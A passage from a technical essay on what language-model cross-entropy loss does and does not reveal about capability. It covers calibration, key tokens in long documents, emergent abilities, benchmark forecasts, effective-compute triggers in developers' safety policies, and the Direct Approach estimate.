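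The required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence does, because a single wrong answer given with complete certainty has an infinite loss. Too little confidence also raises the loss. A model that is always right with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.51, slightly higher than that of the model that gets a fifth of its answers wrong.

### Ranking and confidence

Developers can often correct a model's confidence without retraining it. They divide all its scores by a constant, called the temperature, before the model turns them into probabilities. This changes how confident the model is but not which option comes first. A temperature of 2.65 lowers the second model's confidence from 99% to 85%. Its loss falls to 0.42 nats, below the first model's 0.50, and its answers stay the same. Comparing models at their best temperatures therefore removes much of the problem, but finding those temperatures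 requires a set of questions with known answers.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separate ranking from confidence in the loss itself. They count how many tokens the model scores above the correct one. This rank error e is 0 if the correct token comes first, 1 if it comes second, and so on. Let p(e) be the share of tokens with error e, and Q(e) the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives the correct token in those cases. Let C be the sum of all the Q(e), and q(e) = Q(e)/C. Then

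loss = −Σ p(e) ln p(e) + Σ p(e) ln [p(e)/q(e)] − ln C

The first term, error-entropy, depends only on ranks. The second, self-alignment, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often each rank error occurs and the probabilities the model gives in those cases. The third, the confidence term, lowers the loss when the model concentrates probability on its leading candidates. For the two models above, C is 1 and the third term is zero.

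| | Accuracy 80%, confidence 80% | Accuracy 85%, confidence 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Error-entropy | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Self-alignment | 0 | 0.28 |
| Confidence term | 0 | 0 |
| Loss (nats) | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Here the more accurate model has the lower error-entropy, but error-entropy doesn't measure accuracy. A model that always ranked the correct token second would have an error-entropy of zero, because its errors would be perfectly regular. In practice, trained models rank the correct token first more often than at any other position, so a model with low error-entropy usually makes few errors.

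Yan and colleagues measured the three terms on 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, using text from Wikipedia, the C4 web pages and GitHub. Across all the models, a power law in model size explained 72% to 90% of the variance in error-entropy, compared with 67% to 87% for the whole loss. It explained at most 36% of the variance in self-alignment and at most 5% in the confidence term, so they conclude that only error-entropy truly scales.

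The results are less consistent within single model families. Among Qwen models, a power law also fitted self-alignment quite well, explaining 85% to 95% of the variance. On C4, the whole loss followed a power law more closely than the error-entropy did for both Pythia and GPT-2.

The error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. Yan and colleagues use this to explain why the loss falls more slowly than a power law at large scale. But the power laws they fitted have no term for irreducible loss, which would produce the same slowdown. I therefore think splitting the loss this way is useful for describing errors, but the scaling claim is unsettled.

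### Calibration on average

Ordinary pretraining should not produce a model as overconfident as the second one above. In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) explain that at the end of pretraining, a model's loss should equal the mean entropy of its predictions. This entropy measures how uncertain the model is and doesn't depend on which token actually came next. The overconfident model has an entropy of 0.06 nats and a loss of 0.70.

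The argument uses the same rescaling as the temperature. Write z(y) for the score the network gives token y, so that ln q(y) = z(y) − ln Σ exp(z). If we multiply all scores by a number s, the mean loss changes at s = 1 at the rate

average over contexts of [Σ q(y) z(y) − z(actual next token)]

Training can scale the scores up or down by changing the network's last layer. Once it can gain nothing more that way, this rate is zero, and the average score of the actual tokens equals the average score that the model's own probabilities imply. Subtracting the logarithm of the normalising sum from both sides turns this into

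mean entropy of the model = mean log-loss

In other words, the best temperature for a fully trained base model on its training data is already 1. The loss is also the entropy of the text plus the excess loss, so the average entropy of the model's predictions exceeds that of the text by exactly the excess loss. Zucchet and Linderman infer that pretrained models tend to fail by spreading probability over tokens that don't occur, rather than by assigning too much to likely ones.

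Developers usually stop pretraining before it fully converges, so the equality might not hold in practice. Zucchet and Linderman tested it on OLMo 2 models of several sizes, whose training data are public, and found a close match, as they did with Pythia models. After instruction fine-tuning, the equality held on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data.

### Calibration on each question

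This equation constrains only an average, so a model can satisfy it while being badly calibrated on every question. Suppose a model answers two equally large groups of questions, each with two possible answers, as follows:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Mean entropy (nats) | Mean loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 80% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Second group | 75% | 95% | 0.56 | 0.34 |
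| Both groups | 82.5% | 87.5% | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The overconfidence in the first group exactly cancels the underconfidence in the second. The more confident answers are wrong four times as often as the others, so a user who trusted the more confident answers would do worse than one who trusted the others.

Training works against such mismatches. If the network can tell the two groups apart, it can lower its loss by adjusting its confidence on each. But the gain is proportional to the group's share of the tokens, so training puts very little pressure on the network to get its confidence right on a rare kind of question. Zucchet and Linderman report averages over whole texts, in which few tokens answer a question, and don't measure calibration on individual questions.

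The equality also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of up to 16 bits, using a parity task like those described earlier, except that every bit of the string counts. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps, then tested each checkpoint on new strings of familiar lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

On the familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have worked well. On the long strings, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint there had one of the highest losses and was also among the most confident, so its mistakes added a lot to its loss.

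They chose parity because the rule is simple but transformers are bad at extending it to longer strings, which makes the effect easier to find. The experiment used one small network on one task, so we can't tell from it how often the ranking of real language models reverses. The result does suggest checking accuracy directly when a model will face inputs unlike its training data.

### Copying a long string

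In those examples, confident mistakes raise the loss too much, but in a long text they may hardly raise it. Veličković and colleagues prove this for a model that reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and then has to copy the string.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Pasten and others about transformers that predict the next token from the preceding ones. The result requires "compact" position embeddings, a technical condition that most current schemes for representing position meet. If the last symbol of a long input stays the same, changing a small enough share of the input changes such a transformer's predicted probabilities by an arbitrarily small amount.

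1. Suppose the model copies some string correctly at every length, always giving the right bit a probability clearly above one half.
2. Take a long stretch of that string and flip one bit. The changed share of the input is now tiny, so the model's predictions barely move.
3. The model still prefers every bit of the original string. If it always writes the most probable bit (greedy decoding), it writes the original and gets the flipped bit wrong.
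4. The loss on the flipped bit may be large, but numerical safeguards keep it finite, and the average spreads it over the whole string.

Suppose the model gives 99.9% probability to zero at every position, including the one position where the string has a one. Its loss is 6.9 nats there and 0.001 nats at every other position. The average is 0.008 nats per bit for a string of 1,000 bits and 0.0011 for 100,000 bits, which is almost the same as for a string of zeros that the model copies perfectly. If the model is certain of the all-zero string, its average loss on the string it copies wrongly tends to zero as the strings get longer.

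A second result covers models that sample instead of decoding greedily. If γ is the largest chance of error on any bit of the original string, the chance of at least one error in N bits is at most N × γ. When this bound is small and the string is long enough, the model will most likely output the original string even when it is given the altered one. Training on the altered string doesn't help much either, because the one bit the model gets wrong contributes only 1/N of the averaged training signal.

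Veličković and colleagues tested the argument on strings of zeros, with and without a one at the end. They used a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter general language model from Google. As the strings got longer, both models' predictions for the two strings grew more alike. The predicted probability of the final one fell sharply, while the average losses on the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it can't count reliably and sometimes predicted the end of the string too early.

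The theorem shows that a failure exists for every sufficiently long string of this kind. It doesn't establish how common such strings are or how long they must be, and for a given model the required length could be longer than any document it will read. Most text doesn't consist of a thousand identical symbols followed by an exception, but people do use models on somewhat similar documents, such as long tables where one figure has changed or contracts that depart from a template in one clause. Because of the Gemma test, I take the risk seriously for such documents, but the test doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

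The loss on the flipped bit alone would have revealed the mistake, so this failure comes from the averaging, unlike the one in the two-way example, which came from the logarithm.

### Key tokens in long documents

Average loss can hide poor predictions on the tokens that matter, and long documents are the best-studied example. Most words depend on the sentences just before them, so a model can predict them well without remembering the rest. Developers have often reported low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model can use them, but *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts.

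*What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) begins with a task in which a model reads a long list of labelled lines and has to repeat the number on one of them. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires finding the line. Perplexity on the number followed accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

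Ordinary text has no marked answers, so they use a strong model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. This evaluator predicts each token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from only the last few thousand tokens. A token counts as a key token if

ln q(token | full text) − ln q(token | recent text) > 2 and ln q(token | full text) > −2

The first condition means that the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires a probability of at least 13.5% with the full text, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with all of it. In the line-finding task, the two conditions together separated the numbers from the other tokens with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the first condition alone.

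LongPPL is a model's perplexity on the key tokens only. Fang and colleagues calculated it for nine models on government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three long-document benchmarks. The correlations were −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84, so lower LongPPL went with better scores. For ordinary perplexity on the same reports, the correlations were −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33. Fang and colleagues also gave key tokens more weight in training. In the most favourable setting, this raised Llama 2's accuracy on the line-finding task from 24% to 46%, but the gain was never more than 2 points when the training text was scientific papers instead of books.

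Those correlations could have been partly luck, because they came from so few models, which differed in many ways. A much better controlled comparison now supports them. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data with the same tokenizer, then trained each one further on long texts. The models differed in small design choices, such as how they normalise the inputs to attention and whether some layers attend only to nearby tokens.

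The models' scores on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Pretraining loss explained 29% of the variance in these scores, and loss at the end of the long-text training explained only 6%. The number of unfavourable design choices in a model, out of a possible four, explained 67%. LongPPL, in contrast, agreed closely with HELMET and with a second benchmark.

This is a clear exception to the perplexity–capability correspondence, which rests mostly on tests with short questions.

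The loss can miss so much partly because there are so few key tokens. Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of tokens in the government reports met even the first of their two conditions. If a model gave each of those tokens one and a half times the probability, its average loss would fall by about 0.04 nats at most. LongPPL does register such gains. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to track models through further training on long texts, and found that it fell predictably while scores on long-document tasks kept improving.

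LongPPL needs an evaluator that is good at using long texts, and it doesn't work if a model selects its own key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found it unstable on documents with fewer than ten key tokens. LongPPL also doesn't work well on short texts. In a comparison of styles of written reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for LongPPL and 0.82 for plain perplexity.

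### Decision tokens in reasoning

In a written solution, the tokens that matter are those where the model commits to an approach or makes a mistake. To look for them, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They measured the entropy of the model's prediction at each of over a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at just over half of the tokens, which means the model was almost certain what to write, and above 0.672 nats at only a fifth. The uncertain tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the most certain ones mainly completed words, formulas or code.

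They then changed the sampling temperature separately for uncertain tokens and for the rest. Lowering it at uncertain tokens hurt the model's results considerably more than lowering it elsewhere. They also trained models by rewarding correct final answers, but updated them only on the most uncertain 20% of tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 competition and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 one than when trained on all tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the results were about equal. Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

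A token's entropy is not a reliable sign of whether the token affects the answer. A model may split its probability between "thus" and "so", which lead to the same proof, or put almost all of it on a wrong digit. Other researchers therefore change a token and check whether the final answer changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from correct solutions, replaces one token with the model's next most probable choices and has the model finish each version. It counts the token as critical if all of these replacements lead to wrong answers. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) reports that replacing tokens its method had identified as critical raised accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

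A single token that determines whether an answer is correct has almost no weight in the average loss over a long solution. Suppose a solution has 2,000 tokens and its correctness depends on one of them. If the model's probability of choosing that token correctly rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of success nearly doubles, but its loss on the solution falls by only 0.0003 nats per token.

### Two hundred decisions in a row

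Most long tasks depend on many decisions, so small differences in reliability compound. Suppose a model must get all 200 decisions in a task right, and it has the same probability of getting each one right, independently of the others.

| Reliability per decision | Log-loss per decision (nats) | Chance that all 200 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0101 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 0.0050 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 82% |

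The models in the first and last rows differ by 0.009 nats per decision. If the whole solution has 4,000 tokens and they predict the other 3,800 equally well, their average losses differ by only 0.00045 nats. That is as small as the effect of the one-in-10,000 skill discussed earlier, yet one model usually fails and the other usually succeeds.

Under these assumptions, the total loss on the decisions determines the chance of success, which is exactly e^(−total loss), so halving the total loss changes the success rate to its square root. But the total grows with the number of decisions, and the average loss doesn't show that number. An average loss that is low enough for a task with ten decisions can be far too high for one with a thousand.

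Real mistakes are not independent. If a model makes most of its errors on the same few difficult problems, it will solve more of the others than the table implies. A model that always writes its most probable token also fails less often than its probabilities suggest, as long as the correct token is the most probable one.

A more important objection is that models can notice and correct their mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 99% of decisions and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. Its chance of success is then

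(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^200

If the model repairs half of its errors, it succeeds 37% of the time, and if it repairs nine in ten, 82%. Repairing nine in ten helps as much as making a tenth as many errors. As we saw earlier, the average loss on held-out text is a poor measure of r, the share of errors the model repairs. A program that runs the model's code and reports the errors can also raise r without changing the model's loss.

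Some evidence suggests that reasoning models try to correct themselves. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are more common in solutions that end in a wrong answer, and suggests that models use them to revise faulty reasoning. Because those attempts failed, they don't show how often correction works. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) prevented models from writing a similar group of words. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell significantly, while blocking other words had little effect. This suggests that the words help models reach correct answers, but they also introduce ordinary next steps, so some of the loss in accuracy may not come from missing corrections.

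How soon a model goes back also seems to matter. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) finds the first token in a wrong solution where the chance of a correct answer drops sharply. In 18 of 19 comparisons, restarting from just before that token led to more correct answers than restarting from the later point where the model had almost no chance of recovering.

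## Can loss forecast when an ability will appear?

A developer planning a larger model can estimate its loss in advance from a scaling law. It is harder to predict what the model will be able to do, especially whether it will have an ability that smaller models lack. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. By this definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

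An emergent ability is one where accuracy stays at chance over a wide range of training computation and then climbs. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model family, needed 68 billion parameters on the same test.

When scores stay flat as models grow, people can also underestimate what a method can achieve. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without either of the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

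### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires ten tokens, a model is equally likely to get each one right, and every tenfold increase in computation halves the loss per token.

| Computation (relative) | Loss per token (nats) | Probability of each correct token | Probability that all ten are correct |
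|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.35 | 71% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 84% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 92% | 42% |

The loss falls by the same factor in every row. But on a test of 500 questions that accepts only perfect answers, the first two models would probably get zero or one right, and the last about 210. Someone who looked only at these scores would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

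Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six emergent tasks, they found that log-loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this improvement doesn't explain why the scores jump or predict the scale at which they will. They also noted that some emergent tasks are multiple-choice, so a model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. Multiple-choice accuracy can still jump because it depends on which option has the highest probability.

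The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability is still emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but improves steadily on a finer one. For someone who needs a correct phone number, nine right digits out of ten are useless, so the jump in usefulness is real. But the finer measure shows that the learning behind the jump was gradual, which gives a forecaster a trend to extrapolate. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accepted that some jumps might be genuine discontinuities rather than artefacts.

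### A threshold at 2.2 nats

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) looks for such discontinuities by plotting performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. The researchers trained over 30 models with the same architecture and tokenizer on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Another 28, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The twelve test sets covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, pronoun resolution, exams and school mathematics.

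Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same on all twelve test sets. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against computation, each model size formed a separate curve on most tasks. On eight of the test sets, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were the MMLU exam questions, their Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K math problems. On these, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to improve.

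To check whether this was an effect of scoring, Du and colleagues measured two continuous quantities on MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this means little, because a model can get a lower score without learning anything about the questions. On four-option questions, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75. The Brier score in their experiments fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

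Du and colleagues make the same objection to the results of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had found that the jumps on four tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Assuming that the published scores were divided by the number of options, Du and colleagues calculate the score for random guessing and find that only the largest model beat it. The smooth curve is weak evidence of gradual learning, because almost all of it is worse than random guessing.

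This is a good answer for the exam questions, but the GSM8K results are still open to the original objection, because Du and colleagues scored only whether the final number was right after a solution of several steps. The evidence for a threshold also comes almost entirely from the three long training runs, because the 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four tasks. Public models could not provide a check because the largest Pythia model was still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and the LLaMA developers had not released intermediate checkpoints.

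### What the threshold explains

A loss threshold explains why an ability can appear at very different model sizes. If an ability appears at a loss of 2.0 nats on the text used for the original Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 68 billion parameters to reach that loss, while one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 10 billion. LLaMA-13B could likewise beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters because its developers had trained it on more and better-filtered text.

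But the threshold doesn't explain why the ability appears at that loss. Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This is the definition by Wei and colleagues with loss in place of size, and it is no more useful for forecasting. Du and colleagues had to train models past the threshold to learn that it was 2.2 nats. The accuracy of a model at 2.4 nats would not have shown whether MMLU accuracy would start to improve at 2.2, at 1.9 or never.

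Other developers can't reuse the figure either, because it depends on the tokenizer and the corpus, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

It is also unclear why four different tests should share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that these tasks are harder than the other eight. For MMLU and C-Eval, the models may instead have been learning to answer with a letter, which happened at about the same time on all multiple-choice tasks in the ladder experiments. But this can't fully explain the shared threshold, since models improved early on RACE, which also uses multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K has no options to choose from.

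### Luck in the random seed

A threshold implies that every model with a low enough loss has the ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested a related assumption, that training runs of the same size turn out alike. They trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly failed.

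As the networks grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but someone who trained only one network per size could see a sudden jump. If the chance of success is 10% at one size, 40% at the next and 90% at the third, the most likely result is two failures followed by a success. Using the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues could find some seeds that gave a smooth curve and others that gave an abrupt one.

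The networks still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest token loss in each answer averaged over the answers, so strict scoring did not create the groups. There was also a real threshold at three layers. Networks with fewer layers essentially never succeeded, and at three layers some suddenly did. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so single runs would suggest a higher threshold. Loss on familiar data might not have revealed this limit, because even one-layer networks were perfectly accurate on numbers of the lengths they had trained on.

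To see whether language models behave similarly, the researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random values, then trained the models further on news mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was MMLU, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not produce valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, which is chance level. Their losses on the answers also formed two groups. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around chance or better.

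This procedure takes much less compute than pretraining from scratch 80 times, but it mostly tests whether a model relearns the answer format. It therefore doesn't show how much luck affects reasoning or knowledge in a full pretraining run. If reasoning and knowledge behave the same way, a forecast should give both the probability that a run will succeed and how well a successful run will do.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

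The best-known early forecast comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023). As Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, recount, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from up to 1,000 times less computation. The predicted quantity was the average of the logarithm of the pass rate, the probability that the model's program passes all the tests for a problem:

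average of −ln(pass rate) = a × C^−k

where C is the training computation and a and k are fitted numbers. This is a log-loss on success, so it is unsurprising that it behaves more like a loss than like a score. It doesn't determine how many problems a model solves. A model that passes two problems 10% of the time each has an average of 2.3 nats, and so does one that always passes the first and passes the second 1% of the time. The second model's average pass rate is five times as high. OpenAI also noted that performance on some individual problems got worse with scale before it got better.

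Later researchers have forecast ordinary benchmark scores. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and predicted their average error over 17 tasks from their loss L on C4 web pages:

average error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a very poor model, and k and γ are fitted constants. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) predicts scores on individual benchmarks in two stages, like the ladder experiments. It fits a power law from computation to pretraining loss, then a straight line from loss to score.

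Krajewski and colleagues left out the loss and predicted scores directly from computation:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that random guessing counts as 0. Suppose Q is 20% and α is 0.2. Successive tenfold increases in computation raise Q to 36%, 53% and 67%, while successive tenfold decreases from the 20% starting point lower it to 8% and 2%. The formula therefore gives an S-shaped curve with only two fitted numbers.

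| | Route | Target | Increase in computation over the fitted models | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss to average error | Average of 17 tasks | About 20 times | Within 1 point |
| Chen and colleagues | Computation to loss to score | Six benchmarks, separately | 5 and 10 times | Within 5% and 10% of the score |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Computation to score | Twelve benchmarks, separately | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0% or 4.7% of the score, on average |

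Krajewski and colleagues report the 2.0% error in a comparison with two-stage methods, which had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. They attribute the difference to errors that build up over the two stages. However, the errors they report separately for each of the twelve benchmarks average 4.7%, ranging from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13% on a programming test, so the advantage may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

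Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Predicting the loss first, and then the score from the loss, was much more accurate than predicting scores directly. The disagreement probably has more to do with the curves and data the two groups used than with whether loss is useful. For their direct method, Chen and colleagues fitted the score with a plain power law, which has no upper limit, and on most benchmarks only about three of their small models had risen above chance. Their two-stage method had many more data points because it could use checkpoints from the middle of each training run. Krajewski and colleagues used a curve that levels off and fitted it to far more runs.

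Loss also has an advantage over computation as a predictor when the training data changes. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone, and these scored at chance on code and mathematics, even though they used the same amount of computation as some earlier models. A formula based only on computation could not have predicted this. An average loss might not have helped much either, because opposite changes in the losses on code and ordinary text can cancel. Chen and colleagues therefore predict scores from the loss on each domain separately when the share of code changes.

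The step from computation to loss can also fail if developers don't tune the small models thoroughly. Lourie and colleagues could not see a scaling law among models with 4 to 34 million parameters when they tried only four combinations of settings per size. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate scaling law.

None of these methods forecasts when an ability will appear. Gadre and colleagues included only tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. Chen and colleagues discarded checkpoints that scored less than 5 points above chance, and Krajewski and colleagues applied the same threshold to whole runs. These filters sensibly remove noise, but they limit the forecasts to abilities that small models already show. The methods can predict how quickly such an ability will improve, but they have no data to extrapolate from if no small model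 has the ability.

### The other 28 tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested, without such a selection, and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance either got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated too much to show a trend, or showed no trend at all.

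This doesn't contradict the accurate forecast of the average, because errors on separate tasks can cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks are each off by about 5 points in random directions, their average is off by about 1.2 points. A developer can therefore rely on the average to predict whether a model will be better overall, but not whether it will have a specific ability.

The 39% figure is specific to these models and tasks. Many of the models were small, so some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for them. Lourie, Hu and Cho show how much such details matter by comparing ten tasks that also appear in another study. CommonsenseQA scores went both up and down as loss fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in one study but not in the other, whose models covered too narrow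 a range of losses.

The choice of held-out text could reverse a conclusion. When compared at the same loss on C4 text, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. When compared at the same loss on programming languages, the C4 models did better.

### Effective compute

Developers have used loss more modestly, to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. They convert it into effective compute, roughly the computation an older training method would have needed to produce an equally good model. Suppose a new method lowers the excess loss from 0.20 to 0.18 nats with no extra computation. Under the original Chinchilla formula, the old method would have needed about twice the computation to do that, so the new model has about twice the effective compute.

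Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and named cross-entropy loss as one way to track it. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework (2023) used a factor of two, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for a factor of six. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy kept the factor of four but applied it to performance on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.

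With the Chinchilla exponents, a fourfold increase lowers the excess loss by about 19%. These rules only limit how much a model can change between tests, so they don't require anyone to know which ability will appear at which loss. In the ten-token example above, a fourfold increase raises the share of perfect answers from 3% to 10%, which a well-designed test should catch. The rules give less protection if an ability depends on the random seed or barely affects the average loss. Post-training can add abilities without changing the pretraining loss, so Anthropic's policy also required tests at regular intervals.

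### How much text it takes to tell a model from a person

All the forecasts described so far depend on benchmarks. In *The Direct Approach* (2023), the research organisation Epoch AI tried to work out without them what loss a model would need to replace human workers at tasks that produce text. The method starts from the excess loss, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token.

This divergence has a second meaning. Imagine a judge who knows the exact probabilities that both people and the model would give every token, and who has to decide whether a person or the model wrote a text. Each token shifts the odds. If a person wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a person grows by the excess loss per token on average, so

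tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) / excess loss per token

The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so at an excess loss of 0.02 nats per token, the judge needs about 230 tokens, or a long paragraph, to reach odds of 100 to 1. For a model of Chinchilla's size, whose excess loss is between 0.16 and 0.23 nats per token, 20 to 29 tokens are enough. Epoch AI adds a correction for human judges, who need more text because they don't know the exact probabilities.

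According to this argument, if a judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from scientists' own, the model can do the scientists' work, or at least the part that ends up in the paper. A scaling law gives the computation needed to reach the required loss. Epoch AI treats this amount as an upper limit, because there may be easier ways to automate the same work.

The excess loss must be very low for long texts. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, it would have to be 0.00046 nats per token, about as small as the effect of the one-in-10,000 skill discussed earlier. Estimates of the computation needed are also very uncertain. Reaching even 0.02 nats would take about 4 × 10^30 operations according to the original Chinchilla formula, six million times as many as Chinchilla used. It would take about 6 × 10^28 according to the later fit to the same runs by Besiroglu and colleagues, some sixty times fewer.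 The standard error on the irreducible loss in that fit is 0.03 nats, which is larger than the 0.02-nat target, so a developer who had trained such a model could not confirm from its loss that it had reached the target.

### From indistinguishable to able

Even an exact value for the excess loss isn't enough to determine whether a model can do the work, because the formula counts the tokens needed to recognise *human* text, while ability depends on the text the model writes. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that, at every token, it gives a total of 0.5% probability to words no person would write there. Its excess loss is 0.005 nats, so the judge needs about 920 tokens of human text to reach odds of 100 to 1. But when the model writes, it produces one of those words every 200 tokens on average, and a single one is enough for the judge to identify it. A 10,000-token paper would contain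 about 50. Some might be typing errors and others could ruin a proof, and the loss on human text doesn't limit how bad they are.

The excess loss would also have to be low on scientific papers specifically, which have little weight in the average. Researchers would have to estimate the irreducible loss for those papers separately.

If the judge could not tell the model's papers from those of scientists, even after checking the proofs and repeating the experiments, it would be hard to deny that the model makes mistakes only as often as scientists do. But the model would also be no better than the scientists it imitates, so we can't use this argument to predict when a model will surpass them.

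A model can be able to do a job even if its output is easy to tell from a person's. A program that always multiplies two large numbers correctly is easy to tell from a person, who would sometimes make mistakes. Many assistants also have a recognisable style that has nothing to do with how well they solve problems. A model may therefore be able to do a job long before its excess loss is low enough for the Direct Approach to predict that it can, which is another reason to read the estimate as an upper limit.

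### People as next-token predictors

Even small language models appear to predict text better than people do, so matching human performance is probably not a useful threshold for forecasting when an ability will appear. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments. In one, people guessed the next token of a web text. In the other, they judged how likely one candidate token was compared with another, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate a human perplexity. In both, people did consistently worse than even small models such as Ada, one of the smallest versions of GPT-3.

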